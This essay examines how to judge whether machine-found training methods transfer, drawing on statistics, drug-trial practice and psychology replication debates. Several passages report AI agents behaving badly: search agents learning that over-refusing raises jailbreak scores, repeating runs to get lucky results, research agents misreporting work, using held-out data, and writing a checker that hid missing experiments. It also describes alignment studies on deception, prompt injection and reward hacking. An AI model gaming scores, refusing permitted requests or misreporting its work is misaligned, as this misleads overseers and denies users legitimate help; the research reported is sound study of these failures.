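Karpathy's autoresearch agent found its 20 improvements on a 12-layer language model in March 2026. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the gains added up and carried over to a 24-layer model. The time to train that model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that a second round had cut this to 1.65 hours. He had told the agent to look for ideas in a related project, and it brought back changes to the architecture as well as better settings.

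The agent did not search on the 24-layer model, so the selection effect on the 12-layer model cannot explain the shorter training time. Karpathy added that, by default, the agent does something like tuning settings. That makes the transfer more impressive, because good settings often shift as models grow, although going from 12 to 24 layers is a modest step. The leaderboard for nanochat, the project both models belong to, also requires improvements to work at several depths.

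Another participant in the Hacker News discussion asked whether the changes were broadly useful or "just industrialized overfitting" to one combination of model, dataset and hardware. The move to 24 layers only partly addresses this, because both models come from the same codebase, and a gain that depends on how that code loads data or initialises weights would carry over. Running the old and new recipes at both depths on a second dataset, and then in someone else's code, would address the rest.

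The 24-layer result also measures only the combined effect of all 20 changes. Perhaps eight of them help, ten do nothing and two do harm. Removing one change at a time would take 20 runs plus a baseline, and each estimate would be the difference between two runs. A Plackett–Burman design would be better. It needs 24 runs, each with a different set of roughly half the changes switched on, and every change is on in 12 runs and off in the other 12. Each effect is then the difference between two averages of 12 runs, with a standard error of 0.41 times the standard deviation of a single run, compared with 1.41 times when removing changes one by one. At just under two hours per run, this would take about two days.

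The average change saved about 40 seconds, so the design would reliably detect a change of that size only if single runs varied by less than about 35 seconds. Changes that saved more time would be easier to detect. The design also assumes that the changes don't interact much, which seems reasonable if the gains did add up.

### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's August 2026 study comes closest to building a crossed design into an agent's search. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had five agents at a time look for a way to reduce one kind of misbehaviour, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each method, the agents had about 30 minutes to train a small model on one GPU. They worked for up to 48 hours and saw scores on three to five benchmarks, but none of the test questions.

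For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. The agents aimed to maximize the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if the method fails to improve any one of the benchmarks, so a gain on only one benchmark didn't raise an agent's score. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 0% of three gaps scores 0, although its ordinary average is 60%. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a stated goal).

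The researchers also tried searches with only one benchmark. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it was optimised for, but −11.9% and 2.0% on the two others that the normal search would also have used. The researchers retrained the method from its code before scoring it, so a lucky training run is an unlikely explanation. The gain seems repeatable but dependent on something peculiar to one benchmark.

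Three searches on jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), each using a single benchmark, produced a pattern like that of the invented method X. On three benchmarks the search had not used, each winner's average score changed by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but one of the three scores rose and the other two fell. The agents had also discovered that refusing more requests raises the score. On one benchmark, methods rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones.

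In the main searches with several benchmarks, the top method for every failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The researchers then used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it served as a selection set for the later tests. For an independent test they used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test. The selected methods beat the untrained model on Petri for almost every failure.

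The Petri scores also suggest that the later part of the search may have achieved little outside the benchmarks. On deception, where lower scores are better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested only four methods for each of these two failures and treat the pattern as an open question. If the pattern holds, most of the benefit would be real and general, while the later gains on the leaderboard would be noise or specific to the benchmarks.

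The gains also held on larger models. For six failures, the larger model came from the same family as the small one, for example Gemma models of two and nine billion parameters. For the other four, the family changed along with the size. The largest increase in size, 4.7 times, was from a Llama model to a Phi model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore have evidence that the gains are not tied to one family or to small models. If a gain had disappeared in one of those four cases, the result would have been much harder to interpret, because either change could have been the cause.

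The study tested each failure on only one small model, and a different one for each. Sycophancy was the hardest to reduce, but the reason could be the failure itself, the benchmarks or the particular Qwen model. The check for side effects was also fairly loose. Scores for following detailed instructions fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but the check was designed to catch only larger drops.

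The last experiment used a production-scale model. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to reduce all ten failures together in an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. The agent could change only the training data. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

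This is an impressive result, but it does not test whether methods found on small models transfer to large ones, because the agent searched directly on the large model. The agent was also optimising the same Petri audit that produced the 65% figure, so the selection effect has probably raised it somewhat, and some of the gain may be specific to that audit. Scoring the winning checkpoint and the released model on a different set of alignment tests would show how much of the gain is general. Anthropic also notes that the researchers did not test whether the gains in the study last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a production model would normally go through.

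## When does a failed transfer count as evidence against the method?

Suppose an engineer tries a machine-found method on a new model and sees no significant gain. How much this counts against the method depends on how often a useful method would give the same result.

### Power and the weight of a null result

The power of an experiment is its chance of giving a significant result when the method has a gain of some stated size, say two points. Suppose that before the run the engineer thinks a two-point gain and no gain at all are equally likely. In a test at the 5% level, a useless method gives a null result (one that is not significant) 95% of the time. With 30% power, a method worth two points gives one 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of no effect after a null result is

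0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 58%.

With 90% power it is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. Both experiments found "no significant gain", but the first should hardly change the engineer's mind.

Seven independent null results at 30% power would raise the probability that the method does not work to about 89%. In machine learning, such results are often not independent, because seven runs of the same faulty code will all fail for the same reason.

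A possible bug also lowers the power of a single experiment. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the code in the target setting has a bug that removes the gain. An experiment with a nominal power of 90% then detects a two-point gain with probability 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 65%. A null result raises the probability of no effect to only 73%. Checking the code would help more than adding test items, which would make little difference.

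The engineer's confidence before the transfer test also matters. If earlier tests had made the engineer 80% confident in the gain, a null result would raise the probability of no effect from 20% to 25% if the transfer test had 30% power, and to 70% if it had 90% power.

"No effect" here means no effect in the target setting, so it covers testbed-specific gains as well as method failure.

### Ruling out a gain worth having

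The engineer can learn more from the same data by asking whether the gain could still be large enough to matter. In an equivalence test, the engineer chooses the smallest gain worth having, δ, before the run and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gain afterward. If the whole interval lies between −δ and +δ, the method and the baseline are equivalent for practical purposes. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the test combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each limit. Someone who only wants to know whether to adopt the method need only check whether the whole interval lies below +δ.

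In these invented results, δ is two points.

| Estimated gain | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1.5 | −2.0 to +3.0 | Inconclusive |
| +0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 to +1.3 | No gain worth having |
| +1.2 | 0.4 | +0.5 to +1.9 | A real gain, but too small |
| +3.0 | 1.0 | +1.4 to +4.6 | A real gain, probably worth having |

The first two rows have the same estimate and neither is significant, but only the second is good evidence against the method.

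If the method and baseline differ in correctness on a fifth of the items, a test needs about 3,100 items for an 80% chance of ruling out a two-point gain when the true gain is zero. If the true gain is one point, it needs about 12,400, because the true gain is then only half as far from two points. Variation between training seeds would increase both numbers.

Drug trials use a similar limit, called a margin, to show that a new drug is not much worse than an established one. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), a guideline for regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States, calls for researchers to set the margin before the trial. The margin cannot be larger than the smallest effect the established drug reliably has, because otherwise a drug with no effect could pass. The blog Replication Index likewise suggests testing for the smallest effect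 that would be interesting or important, rather than for any effect.

For a training method, δ could be based on the extra compute it needs. A method that adds 10% to training compute should gain more than the baseline would from 10% more training. Setting δ after seeing the interval would undermine the test, because a margin of 3.5 points would turn the inconclusive first row into a finding of no useful gain.

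### Positive controls and room for improvement

Even a narrow interval around zero is poor evidence against a method if no method could have done better in that experiment. The FDA guideline defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If a drug fails to beat a placebo, either the drug did not work or the trial could not have detected a drug that did. The second possibility is familiar from conditions such as depression and anxiety, where drugs that doctors consider effective often fail to beat a placebo even in well-run trials.

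The FDA recommends a trial with three groups, which receive the new drug, a placebo or an established drug. If the established drug beats the placebo and the new one does not, the trial could evidently detect an effective drug. If neither beats the placebo, the trial doesn't show whether the new drug works. A new drug that beats the placebo needs no such check, because the difference itself shows the trial was sensitive enough.

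In machine learning, the third group is a positive control, a method already known to help in the target setting. Its gain should be close to δ, because a control that gains ten points shows only that the experiment can detect gains of about that size. It should also depend on the same parts of the system as the new method. For a method that corrects wrong labels, a label-cleaning technique is a better control than a longer training run, which would help even if the code for changing labels never ran.

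Several of the reasons for a drug trial losing its sensitivity have loose equivalents in machine learning.

| In a drug trial | In a transfer test |
|---|---|
| Patients do not take the drug | A configuration error leaves the method switched off |
| Patients also take a medicine that interferes or reduces the possible response | The target recipe already contains a technique that does the same job |
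| Patients recover anyway, which leaves no room for improvement | The baseline is already close to the best achievable score |
| Patients do not have the disease | The data lack the problem that the method corrects |
| Doctors misclassify outcomes | The grader often marks right answers wrong |

The room for improvement is worth measuring before the run. If the baseline scores 92% and the same model trained on perfect labels scores 93%, no method for correcting labels is likely to gain two points. Using the distance to 100% instead would overstate the room for improvement, putting it at eight points.

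A test can also miss a real difference when scores are near the bottom of the scale. *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* (Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien, 2019) describes a study that compared wordings of a letter asking for charitable donations. In the original experiment, 11.8% of recipients gave money. A later team sent a mass email instead, and fewer than 0.002% gave. With so few people responding, the later experiment could hardly have detected a difference between wordings, however many emails the team sent. A benchmark on which every model scores near zero has the same weakness.

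### Checking the new code on the old testbed

Engineers who move a method to a larger system usually have to rewrite it, and a positive control may not reveal an error in the new code. The direct check is to run the new code on the original model and data, as proposed earlier for Anthropic's April production attempt. If the code does not reproduce the original gain there, its failure in the target setting is not evidence against the method.

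The figure to reproduce is the gain on sealed items with fresh seeds. In the invented case A, the gain was 12 points on the search score but 9 on the sealed items. An engineer who expected correct code to gain 12 points might spend days looking for a bug that does not exist.

This check is also an equivalence test, so finding no significant difference between the old and new results is not enough. A noisy run could show no significant difference even if the new code gained only two points instead of nine. The engineer might instead require the new code to lose no more than three of the nine points. If the estimated loss is one point with a standard error of one, the 90% interval for the loss runs from −0.6 to +2.6 points, and the code passes because the whole interval is below three. A margin of nine would be useless, because code that did nothing could pass.

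If the original developers saved their seeds and training logs, the engineer can find errors more easily by comparing the two versions step by step to see where they differ. Of the 24 runnable systems Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with code, but far fewer came with seeds or execution traces. An outsider can therefore often run the original method but not compare a rewritten version with it step by step.

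Code that passes may still fail at scale, for example because of an error that appears only when the model is split across many chips. Testing in the new system at an intermediate size would catch some of these errors.

### Choices that favour a null result

People who repeat an experiment can bias it too. The FDA notes that researchers have a strong reason to run a careful trial when they hope to show a difference between treatments, because many kinds of error would hide it, and less reason to avoid those errors when they hope to show that the treatments are about equal. An engineer who expects a new method to fail also has less reason to be careful, since a careless experiment will probably confirm the expectation.

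Bryan and colleagues use the term "replicator degrees of freedom" for the choices a replicating team makes when designing and analysing its experiment. In their example, Bryan and another team reported in 2011 that people were more likely to vote after answering survey questions about "being a voter" than about "voting". Skeptical researchers repeated the experiment with more than 14 times as many people and found no effect. They ran it before primary elections, nearly half of which were uncontested, whereas the original elections had attracted wide attention.

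The skeptics then ran a second replication before four higher-profile elections, with 3,078 participants, and again reported no effect. Their main model adjusted for 95 variables, many of them strongly correlated. Bryan and colleagues reanalysed the data in 1,200 ways, some of which used the skeptics' own choices. The median estimate was a 2.9-percentage-point rise in turnout, and 42% of the analyses were significant in a one-sided test. When they shuffled which wording each participant had received, at least as many analyses were significant in only 3.4% of the shuffles. Analyses that adjusted for the skeptics' exact set of variables gave much lower estimates than any others.

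The reanalysis is good evidence that the null result depended on an unusual model. It is weaker evidence that the effect exists, because the researchers were defending their own finding and a two-sided test would roughly double the 3.4%. They also report that 216 of 218 analyses were significant among people surveyed one or two days before the election, but they chose those days after finding the pattern in the same data, so the result looks stronger than it is.

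An unequal tuning budget is often a transfer test's equivalent of a bad choice of variables. If an engineer tries 20 settings for the baseline but runs the new method once, with its old settings, only the baseline gets the 1.9 points of luck in the earlier example, and a true two-point gain appears as 0.1 points. Fresh examples and seeds remove the luck, but the new method is still at a disadvantage if its old settings suit the new model badly. A larger test set would make the result more precise without removing that disadvantage.

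Bryan and colleagues argue that registering a plan in advance is not enough, because a plan can include choices that make a null result likely. They suggest that replicators agree on the plan with the original researchers and run every version the two sides disagree on. This takes almost no compute with survey data. Training a large model 1,200 times is not feasible, but engineers can vary the prompt format, the metric and the choice of test items without retraining. They could save the remaining compute for the one or two training settings that matter most.

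Involving the original researchers does not guarantee a clear answer either. According to Science 2.0, replications of psychology studies were far less likely to succeed if the original authors had not endorsed them beforehand. The authors may have spotted real flaws in those designs, or they may have doubted their own findings.

### When "it depends on the context" is a testable claim

When a method fails to transfer, its developers often reply that the new setting differed in some way that mattered. Psychologists call an unmeasured difference like this a hidden moderator, and they have argued for years about how many failed replications such differences can explain.

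After the Reproducibility Project repeated 100 psychology studies, a team led by psychologist Jay Van Bavel had other psychologists rate how strongly each finding was likely to depend on time, place and culture. NCSE's *Scientific Study Proves Scientific Studies Can’t Prove Anything* quotes Van Bavel's example of a study on how African-Americans react to an advertisement for a "color-blind" workplace. Its result would probably differ between Alabama in the 1960s and Atlanta in the 2000s, while the result of a study on how people perceive abstract shapes probably would not. Findings rated as more dependent on context were less likely to replicate, with a correlation of −0.23.

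Inbar argues in *The association between “contextual dependence” and replicability in psychology may be spurious* that the correlation may only reflect the difference between social and cognitive psychology. Social psychology studies were rated as more contextually dependent than cognitive ones and replicated less often (28% compared with 53%). The correlation was not significant within either field (−0.08 in social psychology and −0.04 in cognitive psychology).

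These null results also come from small samples, of 57 and 43 studies. If the true correlation within each field were −0.23, the two tests would have had only about 40% and 32% power to detect it. A rough 95% interval for the two fields together runs from −0.26 to +0.14, which just includes the original −0.23. Inbar's analysis therefore removes most of the evidence for the claim without showing it to be false. Inbar accepts that cognitive findings may replicate better because they depend less on context, but the two fields differ in many other ways. Van Bavel, Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues (2016), in *Reply to Inbar*, maintain that sensitivity to context helps explain the gap in replication between the fields.

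A more direct test is to run the same experiment in many places. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and O'Donnell, 2018) reports attempts to replicate 28 findings, with 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Each finding was tested in about half of the samples. Fifteen findings (54%) replicated, and the median effect fell from 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications.

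If hidden moderators had caused most of the failures, the failed effects should have been present in some samples and absent or reversed in others. 11 of the 28 effects varied significantly between samples, but most of those were among the largest effects. Only one effect with an average near zero varied significantly. The experiment was probably sensitive enough for this to be informative, because with roughly 60 samples of about 120 people per finding, it would almost certainly have detected variation in the true effects with a standard deviation of 0.2. *Kinds of Replication* cites similar evidence from 68 effects in studies run by many laboratories, most of which varied little or not at all.

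Bryan and colleagues reply that such projects varied conditions that nobody had a theoretical reason to think important, such as whether people took part online. The objection is fair, and sixty laboratories that follow one protocol also share its flaws. But the results still count against the vaguer claim that some unspecified difference between laboratories explains a typical failure.

Much depends on whether the defenders name the condition in advance. After the first replication, the original voting researchers said that the effect required an important election, so the second replication could test that claim. By contrast, *Are we truly special and unique?* describes a failed replication, with Spanish participants, of an experiment about thoughts of death. Reviewers suggested afterwards that Spaniards might care less about being unique, or fear death less, than Americans. Researchers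 could test these explanations by measuring both attitudes and checking whether the effect appears among people who score high on them. Until someone does, the explanations offer a possible reason to keep the original theory but no evidence for it.

For a training method, the claim should specify a feature that can be measured before the run, as in a premise check, and the level of it that the method needs. It should also predict a new setting in which the method will succeed. A condition that only explains failures is very hard to distinguish from an excuse. Such explanations become less believable as they accumulate. If a method fails in three settings for three supposedly unrelated reasons, each with a 30% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is under 3%.

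An engineer should be able to report a failed transfer without first explaining it. According to *Concerns About Replicability Across Two Crises in Social Psychology*, psychologists used to expect a replicating team to offer an alternative theory for its different result. They increasingly accepted that there is sometimes nothing to explain, which made failed replications easier to publish.

### Searches that find nothing

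An agent's whole search can fail too, and people may then conclude that the baseline is already about as good as it can be. That conclusion is justified only if the search would probably have found a better method had one existed. Suppose someone thinks a better method is as likely to exist as not. If the search had a 10% chance of finding an existing one, its failure raises the probability that none exists from 50% to only 53%. If it had a 90% chance, the probability rises to 91%.

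Researchers can estimate that chance by giving agents a problem that people have already solved and withholding the solution. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one such test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval. The withheld solution was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method that would beat a strong baseline.

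Fable 5's method did not improve on the baseline. Sol's method reached 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training considerably. It reached 15% at similar training times, counting only the legitimate part of the method. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs to get a lucky score.

Since SDPO exists, there was something to find. Without that knowledge, a reader might have taken the same logs as evidence that the baseline was near its limit. The 15% describes how well two models searched with a certain budget, and one withheld method gives only a crude estimate of that ability. Even if each model's attempt counts as an independent trial, two failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 78%. Twenty failures on 20 different problems would lower the upper limit to 14%.

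Kirgis and colleagues report a similar result from two other problems. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

Human searches can miss good methods as well. In Anthropic's August study of alignment failures, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks as the agents. The researchers' methods did worse than the agents' best ones, though the agents had far more time. Anyone who saw only the human attempts would have underestimated how much improvement was possible.

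InnovationEval was difficult partly because models had to carry out ideas as well as come up with them. Owen and Bye also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Its log therefore records a method with a known gain as a failure. Running the original SDPO code in the same environment would help show whether Fable's version was faulty or SDPO needed something the environment lacked.

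## What should be required before a machine-found result is accepted?

The evidence a machine-found method needs depends on the claim being made about it. "This change lowers the loss of our small model" is a much narrower claim than "this change will help our next production model", and it takes far less work to check. Several competitions and sciences already have rules for results that come from a long search.

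### Rules that already exist

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model of 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on web text as fast as possible. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues (2024) ask anyone claiming a record to submit enough runs to show, at p < 0.01, that the average loss meets the target. Loss varies from run to run, so a contestant could otherwise try seeds until one gave a loss below 3.28.

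The organisers waive this test for changes that only make the code run faster, since these shouldn't affect the loss. Records 22 to 25 all used the exemption. Later testing showed that two of them, and probably all four, have an average loss of about 3.281 and miss the target. The likely cause is that Jordan had changed some numerical constants while re-timing an older record, expecting a slight improvement. The organisers let the records stand, but the episode is a good reason to test even changes that aren't expected to affect the loss.

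The speedrun's p-value tests whether the average loss is below the target, not whether it is lower than the previous record's. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes a record from May 2026 with an average loss of 3.27865 over ten runs, compared with 3.27941 for the previous code, and gives p ≈ 0.0014 for the improvement. That figure matches a test of whether the new average is below 3.28. Comparing the two sets of runs gives a p-value of about 0.2, so there is no good evidence that the new code reaches a lower loss than the old code run for its full number of steps. The record is still sound because it was for speed. The new code met the target with 30 fewer training steps, and the old code missed it when cut to the same length.

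Parameter Golf, an eight-week OpenAI contest, asked for the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes. According to *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, a new record had to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats (the unit of loss) at p < 0.01. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* adds that the organisers reproduced every record themselves. This check mattered because other participants' agents sometimes copied and built on ideas from invalid submissions that scored unusually well.

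Geneticists have dealt with the selection effect for longer. A genome-wide association study tests around a million independent genetic variants for a link to a disease, so the usual threshold is 0.05 divided by a million, or p < 5 × 10⁻⁸. Geneticists also try to replicate the strongest links in a separate sample of people, because the first sample tends to exaggerate them. Some links are also false, since a laboratory error or a difference in ancestry between patients and controls can produce a link that passes any threshold. A second sample exposes such an error only if it doesn't share it, just as a sealed test set from the same source does not expose a shortcut.

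Some journals offer registered reports, in which reviewers judge the question and the plan before the researchers collect data. If the plan is good, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the result. This makes it harder to change the analysis after seeing the data, and it helps null results get published. A team testing a machine-found method could register the number of seeds, the tuning budget and the smallest useful gain before the test.

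### Preregistering for the next model

Preregistering a plan offers little protection if the researcher can secretly run the experiment first, which is easy when the experiment only involves a language model that is already available. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (June 2026), Thomas, Gligorić and Shah propose that researchers develop the analysis on current models, then register it with a precise rule for which future models are eligible. They then run the analysis that counts on the first eligible model released after registration.

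The researchers tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In one, models judged whether a human or an AI wrote each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, where the true share of AI reviews is presumably zero. In the other, models compared two consecutive days of people's food diaries, where the later day should have fewer calories about half the time. The researchers ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and called a result "hacked" if it was at least three points above the true value. On the peer reviews, 17 of 23 hacks did not carry over to the next model, and neither did 32 of 44 on the diaries. In the test the researchers had preregistered, six of seven hacks disappeared.

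Of the 184 valid published diary results, 44 (24%) reached the three-point threshold. After a hacked result, the next model reached it in 12 of 44 cases (27%). A setup that had produced a false effect on one model was therefore hardly more likely than any other to produce one on the next, as the protocol requires. But about a quarter of the false effects still passed, because three points is a low threshold with only 100 items. A one-sided test at the 5% level would require nine points, and only two of the 184 results were that high, so testing on the next model is fair only when combined with an ordinary significance threshold. When the researchers added real effects to the diary data, a test on the next model detected them about as often as a second measurement on the same model.

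The same protocol could work for training methods. A team would search on existing open models, register the method and its tuning budget, and test it on the next suitable open model. For the commercial models in the study, the median wait would have been 10.3 days, but the wait for a trainable model of the right size may well be longer. A failure would also be harder to interpret, because a gain that depends on the old models and a gain due to chance would both disappear on the new one.

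### Why the logs have to come with the result

A reader of a finished paper can't see how many attempts the agent made or how it chose which one to report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether two systems that write whole papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, use test scores to choose the results they report. For each system, they took 20 research projects and selected five experiments from each that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best validation score had the worst test score. They ran the system's selection step ten times per project with the original scores and ten times with the reversed test scores.

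| System | Experiment chosen | Original scores | Test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best on validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst on validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best on validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst on validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A system that ignored test scores would have chosen about the same way both times. The 200 choices in each condition come from only 20 projects, so they are not independent and the reported p-values are too small, but this is unlikely to explain a jump from 0% to 49%. These are old systems running on old models, and hiding the test scores is an easy fix. In Zou and colleagues' comparison of six agents, The AI Scientist v2 saw only validation scores and had the largest average gain on the test data.

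Luo and colleagues then used an AI auditor to look for four faults: a poor choice of benchmark, data leakage, misuse of metrics and selective reporting. For each fault, the auditor examined 200 projects, half of which had the fault, sometimes because the researchers had planted it. With the paper alone, the auditor was right 51.4% of the time, which is about chance. When it also had the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74.0%. It caught 78% of the faults instead of 47%, and its false alarm rate fell from 44% to 30%. The researchers therefore recommend that journals require logs and code for AI-generated research.

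A false-alarm rate of 30% is still high. If one project in ten had a given fault, only about 22% of the auditor's warnings would be correct. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a current model would probably do better. But no auditor can detect a discarded run by reading a paper that doesn't mention it.

Most newer agents still misreport their work. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents 15 research directions each, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, had proposed the directions. Each agent wrote a paper on each direction and submitted it with its code and logs, and an AI judge checked the submissions against conditions the agents had seen in advance. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 the paper did not match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the records,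 and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. In 23 the agent used held-out data during development. Nearly all the submissions (128) also lacked adequate supporting files, such as a dated plan or training logs for each seed, although the instructions had asked for them.

GPT-6 Astra did far better than the other models, passing the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed. A paper failed if it missed a single condition, but 104 papers would still have failed if they had only needed to meet 90% of the conditions. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which is a concern because it graded its own papers. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a judge built on another company's model regrade 30 of the submissions. The second judge ranked the companies' agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers. If twice as many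 papers had passed across the whole benchmark, about 93 would still have failed.

Few of the failures seem to involve invented results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and found that about four in five of the unsupported ones were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files would accept 87% to 95% of these, so the logs need to link each reported number to the run that produced it. The researchers' own program looks for such links and was right about 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it certified only 23% of the numbers it checked, and most of the others were fine too, so a number that fails this check needs a closer look before anyone calls it false.

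An agent's own checks can repeat its mistakes. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of its schedule. It then wrote a completion checker based on that schedule, and the checker reported that 41 of 41 runs had finished. A checker based on the original plan would have found the four missing experiments.

Auditors also need to run the code. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote and reviewed each other's research for twelve weeks. Agents that reviewed only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so their reviews barely distinguished broken drafts from corrected ones. An editor later turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on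 the authors' data. The main conclusion failed in 77 of the 156 cases where the criticism was major and in 24 of the 120 where it was minor. Another agent audited its own code, found leaked benchmark answers and withdrew its paper. Without the leak, its accuracy dropped from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not a significant result.

The agents were worse at interpreting their results. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% presented it as proof of no effect. An audit of a failed method should therefore check the experiment's statistical power as well as the code.

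Rerunning other people's experiments may soon cost less. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) presents Faraday, an agent trained to reproduce figures from machine-learning papers using a seventh of a GPU. If such agents prove reliable, they could give ordinary papers the independent rerun that OpenAI gave only to its record holders.

### Evidence that grows with the claim

The table lists four claims, from the narrowest to the one people usually care about. "Small runs" are training runs at the testbed's scale, and the compute figures include the baseline.

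| Claim | Required controls | Pass rule | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works on this testbed | Fresh seeds, an equally tuned baseline, sealed items scored once, and an audit of the logs and code | A gain at p < 0.01, leaving out the run that won the search | 20 to 60 small runs |
| It works on this kind of data | The same controls on seven datasets that the search did not use | A gain on all seven, or a significant average gain with each dataset as one observation | About 70 small runs |
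| It works across models | A crossed design with seven model families outside the search, including one released after the team registered its plan | A gain on all seven, or a significant average gain with each family as one observation | About 140 small runs |
| It works in the target setting | A check of the new code on the old testbed, a positive control, and a smallest useful gain fixed in advance | A 90% interval entirely above zero and an estimate at least as large as the smallest useful gain | At least three full-scale runs |

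No organisation uses these four grades. Testing fresh seeds for significance is existing practice in the speedrun, and drug trials already use positive controls and margins fixed in advance. Luo and colleagues propose the logs, and the unreleased model comes from Thomas and colleagues. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues more generally that agents' hypotheses need experiments designed to challenge them. The rest, including the match between claims and controls and the choice of seven datasets, is inferred from how searches have gone wrong. A useless method has about an even chance of showing a gain on any one dataset, so it would show a gain on all seven about once in 128 tries, or just under 1% of the time. With five datasets, the figure would be about 3%.

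The first grade usually takes little compute compared with the search. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours for some 10,000 runs while improving the optimizer in a version of the speedrun. One of their best results was based on 31 runs, which at the average of 1.4 GPU-hours per run is 43 GPU-hours, or 0.3% of the total. Noisier experiments need more runs. If the method under test is itself an agent, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends about nine runs per agent to detect a two-point gain and 36 for a one-point gain, given typical variation between runs.

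A team with a single target model can go straight from the first grade to the fourth, but the two grades in between help it decide whether a full-scale test is worth the money and make a failure in that test much easier to explain. A method designed for large models may have to skip the first grade. Multi-token prediction, for example, would have failed that grade on small models.

### Reading a pattern of results

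The next table matches patterns of results with their likely explanations. It assumes each test was large enough to detect the gain, except where noted.

| Pattern | Likely diagnosis | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The gain disappears with fresh seeds on the old items | A lucky seed | None |
| It survives fresh seeds but disappears on sealed items from the same source | Overfitting to the search items, or leaked answers to them | Search the logs and code for a leak, remove it and rerun on the old items |
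| It survives sealed items but disappears on every new dataset | A shortcut in the original source, or a real gain that needs that kind of data | Rebuild the sealed items so that the suspected shortcut no longer works |
| It is clearly positive on some models and clearly negative on others | A testbed-specific gain | Measure the suspected cause on an untried model and predict the result |
| It disappears in the target setting, and so does the gain from the positive control | An experiment that cannot show an effect | Look for a configuration error and measure the room for improvement |
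| It disappears in the target setting, and the new code also fails on the old testbed | A faulty implementation | Fix the code and repeat both tests |
| The control works and the code passes, but the interval in the target setting includes both zero and a useful gain | Unknown | Add seeds or test items, whichever contributes more noise |
| The control works, the code passes and the interval excludes a useful gain | No useful gain in this setting, so any established gain on the testbed was specific to it | To find out why, change the model, data and scale separately |
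| There is no gain anywhere, even with good tuning, a working control and the method's premise in place | Method failure | None, unless the method's developers name a new condition in advance |
| There is no gain on the testbed but a gain on a larger model | A false rejection by the testbed, or luck in the large run | Repeat the large run with a new seed and retune the small one |

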